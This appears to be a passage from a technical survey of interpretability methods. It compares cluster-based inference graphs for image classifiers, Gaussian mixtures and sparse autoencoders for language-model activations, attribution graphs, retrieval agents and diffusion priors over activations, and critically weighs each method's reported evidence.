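The search starts at the output cluster for the class that the network predicted. It scores every word in the layer below, adding up occurrences over all the images under study, and keeps the best Z. Those Z words become the set to explain, and the search repeats one layer down until it reaches the lowest modelled layer. The selected words are the nodes of the resulting inference graph, and each edge carries the score between a lower word and an upper one. Running the search on all the images that the network assigned to a class gives a class graph, but it can also be run on a single image.

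Z is three in the published VGG-16 graphs. The four modelled layers have dictionaries of 100, 200, 450 and 1,500 words, so a graph shows 12 of 2,250 words. The words chosen in lower layers depend on those chosen in the layers above, so a lower word that matters mainly to the fourth-best upper word will probably not appear. Words with positive scores also rank higher, so a graph mostly leaves out the evidence against the network's answer.

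### How much the dictionaries retain

Konforti and colleagues tested the dictionaries on ResNet20, a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how often each visual word occurred in an image, regardless of position, and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's class from these counts. They repeated this for six layers with dictionaries of different sizes. Larger dictionaries gave fewer errors in every layer except the last. In the last layer, 50 words were enough to bring the error close to the network's own 8.8 per cent, and more words did not help.

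Fifty words therefore retain nearly all the information about the class in that layer. This is less surprising given that a ResNet's final step is to average the vectors over all locations and apply a linear classifier. The results for earlier layers are more informative because they show how much information a coarse dictionary loses before the network has finished processing the image.

The words in this network match classes much less closely than the states of the fully connected network, which matched them almost perfectly by the fourth layer. Even in the top layers, where a receptive field covers the whole image, clusters with the same dominant class are not especially close together, and the dominant class makes up a fairly small share of each cluster. Konforti and colleagues conclude that the vectors stay local and that the final decision depends on several words occurring together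 in different parts of the image.

Sorting by class does appear when the whole image is analysed at once. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) estimated how densely images' full activation vectors fill the space at each layer of the 152-layer network ResNet152. The density had one peak at layer 34 and two by layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes emerged around layer 140. Doimo's method discards any peak that could be a chance fluctuation, so the data determine the number of clusters, whereas a Gaussian mixture with 100 components returns 100 clusters even from a single smooth cloud. The published graphs therefore don't show whether visual words are separate clusters of activity or arbitrary divisions of a continuum.

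### Two compromises

Konforti and colleagues also used the ResNet20 test to choose between two training objectives for the dictionaries behind all their published graphs. The generative objective adjusts the clusters to make the observed activation vectors as probable as possible. The discriminative objective adjusts them so that a linear classifier can predict the image's class from the word counts. They chose the discriminative objective because it gave lower classification error.

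This result was almost guaranteed, because the second objective minimises the quantity used to compare the two. The choice of objective also changes what the graphs are evidence for. Clusters fitted by likelihood describe how the activity is distributed, regardless of what it is used for, whereas clusters trained to separate classes settle where the classes are easiest to tell apart. Words specific to a class are therefore partly a product of the training. The mixture formula still defines a density for each layer, but the published graphs are only nominally generative, because nothing in their training makes samples from that density resemble real activations.

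The other compromise was due to limited memory. ImageNet, the collection of over a million photographs used to train VGG-16, has 1,000 classes, and the dictionaries for all of them would not fit on a 12-gigabyte graphics card. Konforti and colleagues instead trained a separate set of dictionaries for a class and its "neighbours", the classes that the network mistakes it for. A vegetation word in the pineapple model need not match any word in another class's model, so the graphs can't show which parts of the network different classes share.

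The choice of images also affects the scores by changing the background frequency P(t). If the spoke word filled 8 per cent of positions in a set of bicycles, motorcycles and prams, its score would drop from 41.6 to 12.2. The graph would then show only what distinguishes this class from those the network confuses with it.

### The pineapple and the swing

The main class graph explains what VGG-16 classifies as a pineapple. Its three top words are "grassy-head", "pineapple-body" and a rough texture with a rounded lower edge. The grassy head derives mostly from vegetation words in the layer below, which in turn derive from words for green texture and diagonal lines. The body connects to yellow and brown textures lower in the graph. Konforti and colleagues chose these names after looking at six typical patches per word.

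The graph makes sense, and it shows more than a list of important pixels would, since it breaks the class into parts and the parts into textures. But it is weak evidence about how VGG-16 works, because dictionaries trained to separate pineapples from their neighbours should contain pineapple parts.

A second graph covers a single photograph of a pineapple that VGG-16 classified as a swing. The top words are a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage. The rope shape leads down to vertical stripes, then to an isolated vertical line, and finally to green and bright vertical edges. VGG-16 apparently mistook vertical lines in the scene for the ropes of a swing. ResNet50, a deeper network, classified the same photograph correctly, and the two words shown in its top layer lie on the pineapple.

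The difference between the two graphs is weak evidence that ResNet50 found the fruit while VGG-16 was distracted by the background, because the search starts from each network's answer and keeps the words that support it. It looked for evidence of a swing in VGG-16 and of a pineapple in ResNet50, so the graphs would probably differ in this way whatever had caused the error. VGG-16 may also have responded strongly to the pineapple and scored the swing only slightly higher. Starting a VGG-16 graph for this photograph from the pineapple node would show whether it did.

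### Other graphs of grouped activity

Several research groups have drawn layered graphs of this kind from different components. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, an interactive tool for network designers. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) maps the animal parts that a network's filters respond to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents displays of how the classifier GoogLeNet processes one image. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) presents a graph of concepts for each class and extends the approach to vision transformers.

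| Work | What it groups | How it links layers | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konforti and colleagues | Activation vectors at single locations | Counts of lower words in receptive fields | One per layer, but not the training objective for the published graphs |
| Liu and colleagues | Neurons, by average activation for each class | Average weights between groups | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Positions at which a filter responds | Relative positions of patterns in adjacent layers | For positions in one layer, given the layer above |
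| Olah and colleagues | Combinations of locations and channels in one image | Estimated effect of one group on another | None |
| Kowal and colleagues | Segments of images, by average activation | Gradients | None |

CNNVis groups neurons, whereas a visual word groups patterns across all the neurons at a location. CNNVis averages each neuron's activation over the images of each class, which gives ten numbers per neuron for CIFAR-10, and clusters neurons with similar averages. In the top convolutional layer of a test network, the image patches that most excited each cluster's neurons all seemed to come from a single class. Konforti and colleagues found mixed clusters, but the two results are compatible. Clustering neurons by their class averages favours groups with a common class, and looking only at the strongest responses leaves out the responses to lawn and sky, which make up much of the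 activity.

Olah and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates an image's activations as a sum of a few groups with no negative parts. A location can belong to several groups, which suits a patch containing both fur and an ear better than a single label does. However, they note that one image's groups would not work well for another image, so the groups cannot serve as a vocabulary for the network.

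The explanatory graph comes closest to a generative model, and it keeps the spatial information that inference graphs discard. Zhang and colleagues observed that one filter may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse. They treated each positive response as a number of points at that position and fitted a mixture model to the points. The mixture has up to 52 part patterns per filter, depending on the network and layer, plus a component for noise. Each pattern's position follows a Gaussian whose mean depends on where 15 related patterns in the layer above have appeared. They fitted the model from the top layer down using expectation-maximisation. The model gives a likelihood for where a filter responds, but not for the joint activity of all the filters at a location.

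These methods also differ in what a link means. Counts show that two patterns occur together, which does not imply that the network uses one to compute the other. A leaf word may be common under a pineapple word because pineapples have leaves, even if the weights between the two are close to zero. *ConceptFlow* (2025) has the same problem because it links concepts in different layers when their strengths rise and fall together across images. The weights in CNNVis are part of the computation, but a large weight has no effect when its input neuron is inactive. Gradients depend on both weights and activity, but they are reliable only for small changes. Olah and colleagues considered gradient-based estimates sound between adjacent layers and less certain between layers further apart.

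### Evidence from people and from interventions

The 2020 paper on inference graphs includes no human study or intervention, and the abstract of Konforti and colleagues' 2023 journal version mentions neither. Their evidence for the graphs therefore consists of examples and the classification test, which evaluates the words but not the links between them.

An earlier paper, *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015), clustered the activity for each object class and compared the results with a new set of photographs in which annotators had marked the parts of objects. Most clusters detected one to four parts of similar appearance. This supports the idea that local clusters correspond to something people recognise, though not always to a single part.

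Zhang and colleagues asked people how many of a pattern's strongest responses showed the same part of an animal. The model's patterns were considerably more consistent than whole filters. The researchers also measured how much the distance from a pattern to the animal's head, back and tail varied between images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. For VGG-16, this variation was 0.064 for the model's patterns and 0.140 for filters. The model is designed to find patterns with stable relative positions, so some advantage was likely, but the fit did not use the human-annotated landmarks. Each network had been tuned to recognise a single kind of animal, or birds in general, in cropped photographs, an even narrower setting than a class and its neighbours.

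Only Kowal and colleagues intervened in the network. For 50 ImageNet classes, they picked a random concept at each of several layers and subtracted a multiple of its cluster centre from the activations as the image passed through. In every network they tried, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. Concepts with stronger paths to the output also tended to belong to image segments that produced higher scores for the class.

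The control was rather weak. ReLU activations are never negative, so a cluster centre has no negative entries and subtracting it reduces activity throughout the layer. Subtracting a random direction raises about as many activations as it lowers. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from a general drop in activity. Subtracting a concept from an unrelated class would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment also tests the graph's nodes more than its edges, because it measures the effect on the final answer and not on the later concepts linked to the suppressed one.

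Kowal and colleagues also used their graphs to investigate why ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. Unlike the two pineapple graphs, this analysis compared each segment of the image with concepts from both classes. The wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, while the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of four layers onwards. Kowal and colleagues write only that the hood and background "may cause the error", and distances between clusters cannot support a stronger claim.

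## Gaussian regions and sparse features compared on the same tests

The inference graphs of image classifiers describe an activation vector only by its cluster. Shafran and colleagues fitted a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which also describes where in its cluster a vector lies, to activations from two language models. Statisticians have used MFAs since the 1990s. The main alternative for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The paper compares the two on several tests, though the conditions were less equal than a reader might assume from the scores.

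### A region and an offset

To sample an activation vector x from the mixture, first pick a region k with probability πₖ. Then draw a short list of numbers z, the latent factors, from a standard Gaussian, and compute

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre, each column of Wₖ is one local direction, and ε is noise that varies independently for each neuron, with variances Ψ that all regions share. The region's covariance is

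Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

The first term holds the variation that neurons share and the second holds each neuron's own noise. Training adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent to minimise the average, over a batch of B activations, of the negative log-likelihood:

−(1/B) Σᵢ log Σₖ πₖ N(xᵢ | μₖ, Cₖ)

As in any Gaussian mixture, a region's posterior weight is its share of the total density at x:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

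The best estimate of the latent factors, if the vector came from region k, is

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

and the full decomposition is

x ≈ Σₖ rₖ(x) · (μₖ + Wₖẑₖ)

Suppose a region has one local direction of length 3 and noise variance 1, and a vector lies 4 units from the centre along that direction. Then ẑ = (3 × 4) / (1 + 9) = 1.2, and the offset is 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. The model treats the remaining 0.4 as noise.

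With 4,096 neurons, the posterior weights will usually be close to 0 or 1, for the same reason that the states of the fully connected network were so certain. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, retrained such mixtures and divided the log-likelihoods by a temperature before comparing regions. A temperature above 1 makes the weights less extreme. Without such a correction, the decomposition nearly always reduces to one centre plus one offset.

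The data can determine the subspace that a region's local directions span, but not the individual directions. Suppose a region has two directions, (3, 0) and (0, 1), which produce a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The directions (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71) span the same plane and produce the same covariance, up to rounding, so the likelihood is the same for any data. In general, one can replace the matrix of directions W by WQ, where Q is any rotation, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. A name for a single direction may therefore apply only to one training run. An SAE's directions can't be rotated freely in this way, because its penalty favours axes on which most coefficients are zero, and a rotation would usually make more of them nonzero.

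### Choosing a region or adding up directions

An SAE has a single dictionary of directions for the whole activation space. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the hypothesis behind this design, which is that the residual stream represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction. The directions can't all be at right angles, so some interference is unavoidable. Under this hypothesis, a new combination of concepts doesn't need a new direction. A passage that is French, legal, sarcastic and about fishing uses four directions, each of which can be reused in any other combination.

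SAEs do worse with concepts that take a continuous range of values. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied such concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for days of the week formed a loop, and those for colours formed a curved surface. These shapes mattered to the output, since moving an activation gradually from the centre for Wednesday to the centre for Thursday changed the token probabilities smoothly. The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer. Many overlapping features each covered part of a shape, and none of the designs gave each shape a compact group of directions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

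The information is all there, but a single feature shows only a small piece of the concept. This may also explain why two SAE training runs often yield different features, a known weakness that Barez and colleagues list along with dead, duplicated and split features. If many sets of overlapping pieces cover a curve equally well, different runs will find different sets.

A Gaussian mixture suits curved shapes better than sparse features do. Each region can cover a section of the curve, with its local directions following the curve there. A mixture represents combinations of concepts poorly, because it assumes that a single region produced each vector. Posterior weights of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that the two regions are equally likely to have produced the vector, not that both concepts are present.

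In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from known factors. They placed 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres, and made each data point by adding points from four of them. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four factors from 128, so a mixture with one region per combination would be too large to be practical. For each factor, they measured how much of its contribution a method's best-matching component could reconstruct, with a score of 1 meaning perfect reconstruction.

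| Method | Recovery (R²) |
|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |
| SAE | 0.53 |
| The mixture's subspaces, added together | 0.88 |
| Block-sparse methods | 0.93–0.97 |

The paper's block-sparse methods are SAEs whose unit is a small group of directions instead of a single one. They performed best, but on data that fit their assumptions exactly. The test doesn't show whether language models add concepts in this way, and Fel and colleagues call the additive account a hypothesis. The third row is the most useful for judging mixtures. Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces that the mixture had learned but rebuilt each point as a sum over several of them, which more than doubled recovery. The mixture had found roughly the right subspaces, but its rule of one region per vector had limited recovery. Dropping that rule also means giving up the probability model, because the sum no longer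 corresponds to any distribution that the mixture defines.

The local directions make the rule less restrictive, because up to ten things can vary at once within a region. But a mixture has to learn each region's directions separately. If formal and informal texts differ in the same way on every topic, an SAE can represent the difference once, while a mixture has to learn it again for films, cities and medicine. Diffusion models, covered in the next section, assume neither regions nor directions.

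### Twelve mixtures

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. They used two layers of each model, about a third and two-thirds of the way through, and mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large collection of English text, starting from K-means centres. When they started from random centres instead, the fit was worse and the centres ended up closer together.

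At a width of 4,096, a region has 4,096 numbers for its centre and 40,960 for its ten directions, so 32,000 regions have about 1.44 billion. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 218 million weights. The description of one layer's activations is therefore more than six times as large as the layer, though about 280 times smaller than the activations it was trained on. The public SAE that the paper uses for comparison, with 131,000 features, has about 1.07 billion numbers. Neither method is compact in Lillicrap and Kording's sense. Any saving comes in describing a single activation, for which the region model uses a region label and ten coordinates instead of 4,096 numbers.

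To find out what the regions represent, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read 25 typical contexts for each region in a sample. Some regions were narrow, such as those for the words "in" and "National", while others covered a broad theme, such as films or emotions. In Gemma-2-2B, larger mixtures had more narrow regions, but in Llama-3.1-8B most regions were still broad even with 32,000 regions in the mixture. As a check, three people labelled 29 regions and agreed perfectly with one another and with GPT-5-mini, so this result seems reliable.

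The labels for local directions are much less reliable. GPT-5-mini labelled each end of a direction as semantic (about meaning) or syntactic (about form), and it labelled more directions as syntactic in narrow regions. People agreed only weakly on this task, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The axes are also arbitrary, so a different rotation of the same subspace might have received different labels. The examples are still suggestive. In the "National" region, the centre makes words like "Museum" and "Championship" more likely, while one direction favours "League" and "Football" and another favours "Committee" and "Congress".

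Broader concepts often extend over several regions. For 670 regions, GPT-5-mini judged how many of the three nearest regions had the same theme. At least one did for 61 per cent of the regions, and all three did for 20 per cent. Overall, about 39 per cent of neighbours matched. That is probably far above the rate for random pairs, but the size of the difference is unknown without a figure for that rate.

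### Are the parts interpretable?

Shafran and colleagues also decomposed 50 activations with each method and counted how many of the parts made sense in context. On average, about 75 per cent of the active SAE features did not make sense. When each part was weighted by its length, the interpretable share was 29 per cent for SAEs and 96 per cent for mixtures.

The gap is large, but the tests for the two methods were different. An SAE feature passed if its description on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, was related to the text. Those descriptions are machine-written, so a good feature with a bad description failed. A mixture's offset passed if the activation resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the region's subspace more than the ten farthest points. This test is fairly easy, because nearest neighbours in activation space tend to be similar whatever the method. A mixture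 also usually has only two parts to judge, and the score does not measure what they leave out.

How much they leave out depends on the layer. The paper's text says that SAEs reconstruct activations better in every setting, but its own table of mean squared errors shows otherwise:

| Layer | SAE | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
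| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

The SAE's error was slightly higher than the largest mixture's in one layer and almost six times as high in layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B. The second result looks odd, because even K-means with 1,000 centres had an error of only 0.007 in that layer, less than a third of the SAE's. Either the SAE is poor at that layer or something went wrong in running it. Elsewhere the methods are fairly close, considering that an SAE can use many features per activation and the mixture uses one region. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture of the same size, so the mixture's local directions capture real structure.

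### Locating a variable

The next test measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. The experimenter copies that part from one prompt's activation into another's and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. In the RAVEL tasks, the information is the continent, country or language associated with a place. In the MCQA task, it is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

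All the methods in the table below used labelled examples to learn which parts to copy. Desiderata-based masking (DBM), the strong supervised baseline, selects among the activation's own coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA), SAEs and mixtures each provide different parts to select from. DAS, the best supervised method, learns its own directions from the labels. Scores are percentages.

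| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
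| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five. They lost to DBM on answer position in both models, and also to PCA in Llama-3.1-8B.

Shafran and colleagues trained new, small mixtures on the benchmark's own training prompts instead of using the large mixtures described above. They used 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best of several settings. The SAEs were general-purpose and trained on ordinary text. The scores therefore show that a small mixture fitted to a task can locate the relevant information, but they are little evidence of how a mixture of 32,000 regions trained on the Pile would perform.

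It is also doubtful that the regions contributed much. Shafran and colleagues ran a control with a single factor analyzer, which has one set of directions and no regions, and it scored the same on RAVEL as the mixture. In a second control, on Gemma-2-2B, they let the mask select only region centres and no local directions, and the RAVEL scores again hardly changed. All five wins over DBM were on RAVEL, so given these controls, they don't favour either account. Training on the benchmark's own prompts may also explain much of the advantage over SAEs.

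MCQA separates the methods better. The single factor analyzer scored about 35 per cent on both models, and restricting the Gemma mixture to its centres cut its score from 80 to 39. Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder variables need local structure. PCA's results count against this conclusion, because PCA also uses one global set of directions and scored 77.9 and 74.3 on the two models. The single factor analyzer had only 25 or 50 directions, as many as one region of the mixture, so it may have scored poorly because it had too few directions rather than too few regions.

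### Steering towards a centre

Steering means changing activations while the model writes, in order to push its text towards a concept. With an SAE, the usual method is to add a multiple of a feature's direction. With a mixture, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

new x = (1 − α) · x + α · μₖ

With α = 0.4, the result is 60 per cent of the original vector plus 40 per cent of the centre. Moving towards a centre suits it better than adding it, because a centre is a point rather than a direction. In a trial on layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, moving towards centres scored 0.24 on average, compared with 0.124 for adding them. SAE features instead scored higher when added (0.195) than when the vector was moved towards them (0.177).

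In the main experiment, the models continued the words "I think that" at 15 intervention strengths for each of 250 randomly chosen centres or features per setting. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency. The final score for each centre or feature is the harmonic mean of these two ratings at its best strength, so it is low if either rating is low. The mixtures' median score was about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher on Llama-3.1-8B, where an exception at layer 8 lowered the average. Larger mixtures did no better than small ones.

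The mixtures' advantage came from expressing the concept more strongly, but their text was less fluent. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, they scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for fluency, compared with 1.00 for the SAE. The trial scores are also low, given a maximum of 2. Telling the model in the prompt which concept to discuss worked better than any unsupervised method, as did ReFT-r1, which learns its steering directions from labelled examples. For someone who only wants to steer a model, a mixture is therefore a better tool than an SAE but not the best one. The result also shows that the model tends to write about a region's theme when its activations are moved towards the region's centre. This is a causal finding, although one would expect something similar from the average of any coherent set of activations.

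### Following features through the layers

The best argument for features concerns tools that mixtures don't have. Researchers can trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and to the output. They usually do this with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what an MLP computes from its input, whereas an SAE only reproduces a given activation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the method, called an attribution graph. For a fixed prompt, the contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

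A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is how active s is. The weight w combines the direction that s writes to the residual stream, the effect of the layers in between, and the direction that t reads. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and researchers delete links with negligible contributions to make it readable.

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split the input to a later feature into a contribution from each earlier feature. The posterior weight of a Gaussian region can't be split this way, because it depends on squared distances and is normalized across all the regions.

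A concept that persists through ten layers can appear in the graph as ten separate features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a remedy, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature found in one layer can contribute directly to the reconstructed MLP output of every later layer. The graph then needs only one node for the concept, but training takes a lot of compute, and the amount grows with the number of features and layers. The open-source program circuit-tracer computes these graphs, and Neuronpedia displays them for selected models (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, 2025). *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for cross-layer transcoders.

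Each attribution graph applies to only one prompt and describes a substitute model that treats attention as fixed, so it doesn't explain how attention selects earlier tokens. But it connects layers through the network's computation rather than through counts of which patterns occur together.

### Looking activations up instead

A much simpler alternative to both methods is to search their training data. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether trained methods such as SAEs find anything that such a search would miss. They stored 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, each with the text around it, and gave a language model tools to search the collection. To find the concepts in an activation, this agent retrieves similar activations, reads their texts and guesses a theme. It then removes the theme's direction from the activation and searches again with what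 is left.

The agent was compared with an SAE and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Each detection score below is the chance that a method ranks an example of a concept above a non-example. In the hard cases, the non-examples are on the same topic as the examples but lack the concept.

| Task | Retrieval agent | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
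| Detecting a concept, all cases | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a concept, hard cases | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering, combined score | 0.20 | – | 0.02 |
| Finding a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the user's assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The agent also named more of the main concepts in congressional bills and Wikipedia passages than either competing method. For the secret words, which other researchers had trained models to hint at but never say, it made only one search per activation.

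For detection, steering and gender, the agent wrote contrasting sentences itself instead of retrieving them, and took the difference between their average activations. Those results show that a simple contrast between examples is hard to beat, but they are not evidence for retrieval. On the congressional bills, the agent did badly until the researchers added legal documents to the collection. Being able to add documents is an advantage, since an SAE can't learn a new subject without retraining, but the SAE did not get the same hint about what the test would cover.

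Balasubramanian and Feizi did not test a mixture, but their question also applies to mixtures, because people name a region by looking up typical texts for it. A fair comparison would check whether the region's texts describe an activation better than the texts of that activation's nearest neighbours do. If they don't, the mixture may still be useful as a compressed summary of the 26 million vectors, which have 3,584 numbers each, or about 93 billion in total. None of the tests in this section measure compression.

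### One layer at a time

Each mixture describes one layer and treats every activation as a separate draw. It has no transition probabilities between layers or tokens. Region 500 in layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B has no defined relation to any region in layer 22, so the mixtures can't produce a state path like the one for the misread car.

One could add transitions by counting how often each region in one layer leads to each region in another. With 32,000 regions per layer, the table would have about a billion entries, so 100 million activations would give an average of one observation per ten entries. With 1,000 regions, there would be about 100 observations per entry. That is feasible, but each region would cover a wide range of text, and the chain would lose any information the network carries forward that is not in the region labels.

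## Diffusion models that learn the distribution of activations

Luo and colleagues trained the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model like those behind many image generators, on activation vectors. They wanted a model of activations that assumes neither the regions of a Gaussian mixture nor the sparse directions of an SAE.

### From noise to an activation

Training starts with a real activation vector h, with each neuron rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The program draws a vector ε of Gaussian noise and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two vectors:

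h_t = (1 − t) · h + t · ε

At t = 0 the mix is the activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, it lies on the straight line from one to the other, and the direction of that line is ε − h. A network u receives only the mix and t, and learns to predict the direction by minimising the average of

‖u(h_t, t) − (ε − h)‖²

To sample an artificial activation, the algorithm starts from pure noise at t = 1. It then repeatedly computes the predicted direction, takes a small step against it, and lowers t by the step size, until t = 0. This version of diffusion is called flow matching.

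Many pairs of h and ε produce the same mix, so the best prediction is an average over them. Suppose a layer has a single neuron that outputs 2 for half the inputs and −2 for the rest. At t = 0.5, a mix of 0.6 could come from h = 2 and ε = −0.8, or from h = −2 and ε = 3.2. Noise of 3.2 is much rarer than noise of −0.8, so the first pair has a probability of about 99.2 per cent. The average direction is therefore 0.992 × (−2.8) + 0.008 × 5.2 = −2.74, and following it to t = 0 in one step gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 2.74 = 1.97.

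Weighing the two pairs uses the same Bayes' rule calculation that gives the posterior weights of a mixture. But training does not specify that there are two clusters, and the network need not store their probabilities anywhere a researcher could read them.

Luo and colleagues trained GLPs on one billion residual-stream activations, collected by running web text through Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller Llama model with about a billion parameters (Llama-1B). The GLP is a deep stack of blocks with the same design as Llama's MLPs. For Llama-1B, they trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. The largest has more than twice as many parameters as the whole language model, though it models only one layer's activations.

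### How close is the fit?

One of their measures is the Fréchet distance between a set of artificial activations and a set of real ones. In its usual form it is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two sets, C₁ and C₂ their covariance matrices, and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For a single neuron this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. On Llama-1B, the distance was 0.53 for the GLP's samples and 1.99 for SAE reconstructions. Two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart, because finite samples always differ a little, so 0.22 is the practical floor.

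The GLP did better even though it started from pure noise, while the SAE reconstructed real activations. But the SAE was also at a disadvantage, because its reconstructions leave out whatever the few active features don't capture. They will therefore tend to vary less than the originals, which raises the distance even when each reconstruction is close to its original.

The larger problem is that the distance depends only on means and covariances. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 is at distance zero from the neuron that outputs only 2 and −2, even though the neuron never outputs 0, the Gaussian's most likely value. Similarly, a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted to the real activations, should come close to the floor of 0.22 and beat the GLP. A score of 0.53 therefore shows that the GLP's samples have roughly the right centre and spread, but it does not show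 whether they reproduce clusters, curves or any other structure that would be a reason to use a diffusion model.

The added-loss test is more demanding because it measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its real activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose by 0.051 with the GLP and by 0.198 with the SAE. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 5 per cent with the GLP and 18 per cent with the SAE.

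A GLP has no encoder, so for this test Luo and colleagues mixed each real activation with an equal amount of noise and had the GLP remove the noise. At that noise level, 4,096 neurons can still carry up to 2,048 bits about the original activation. Less noise would improve the score, and with no noise (t = 0) any model would score a perfect zero. The SAE faces a different restriction, because it has to rebuild the vector from a short list of active features. The result therefore shows that the GLP restores details the language model needs, which a plain Gaussian might well fail to do, but the ratio of 0.198 to 0.051 does not measure how much better the GLP describes the activations.

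### The scaling law

The training loss fell smoothly as Luo and colleagues spent more computation. They fitted the curve

loss = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate of C is six operations per parameter per training example. For 3.3 billion parameters and a billion activations this comes to about 2 × 10¹⁹, at which the formula gives a loss of 0.76.

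These losses are averages per neuron. A model that treated the neurons as independent Gaussians with the right means and variances would have a loss of π/2, or about 1.57, so the GLP has learned a great deal about how neurons vary together. With unlimited computation, the formula predicts a loss of 0.52. Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because the mix is never enough to determine exactly which activation went into it. Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the gap between the loss and 0.52, since 60^0.169 is about 2, and would thus lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.64.

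Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, repeated the exercise on ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. Their best GLP had a Fréchet distance 2.42 times its floor, almost exactly the ratio that Luo and colleagues reached. The reported exponents, 0.056 for ESM-2 and 0.169 for Llama-1B, probably overstate the difference in how fast the GLPs improved. The ESM-2 runs covered too small a range to estimate a floor for the loss, and 0.056 is about what their losses give with no floor subtracted. The formula for Llama-1B, treated in the same way over a similar range, gives about 0.06.

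### Correcting a steered activation

Strong steering tends to ruin a language model's text, and a likely reason is that the altered activations are unlike any the model produces by itself. A GLP can correct them. The experimenter adds the steering vector, mixes the result with noise up to some intermediate t, and follows the flow back to t = 0. The noise obscures the unrealistic details and the GLP replaces them with realistic ones, while a large shift towards the concept mostly survives.

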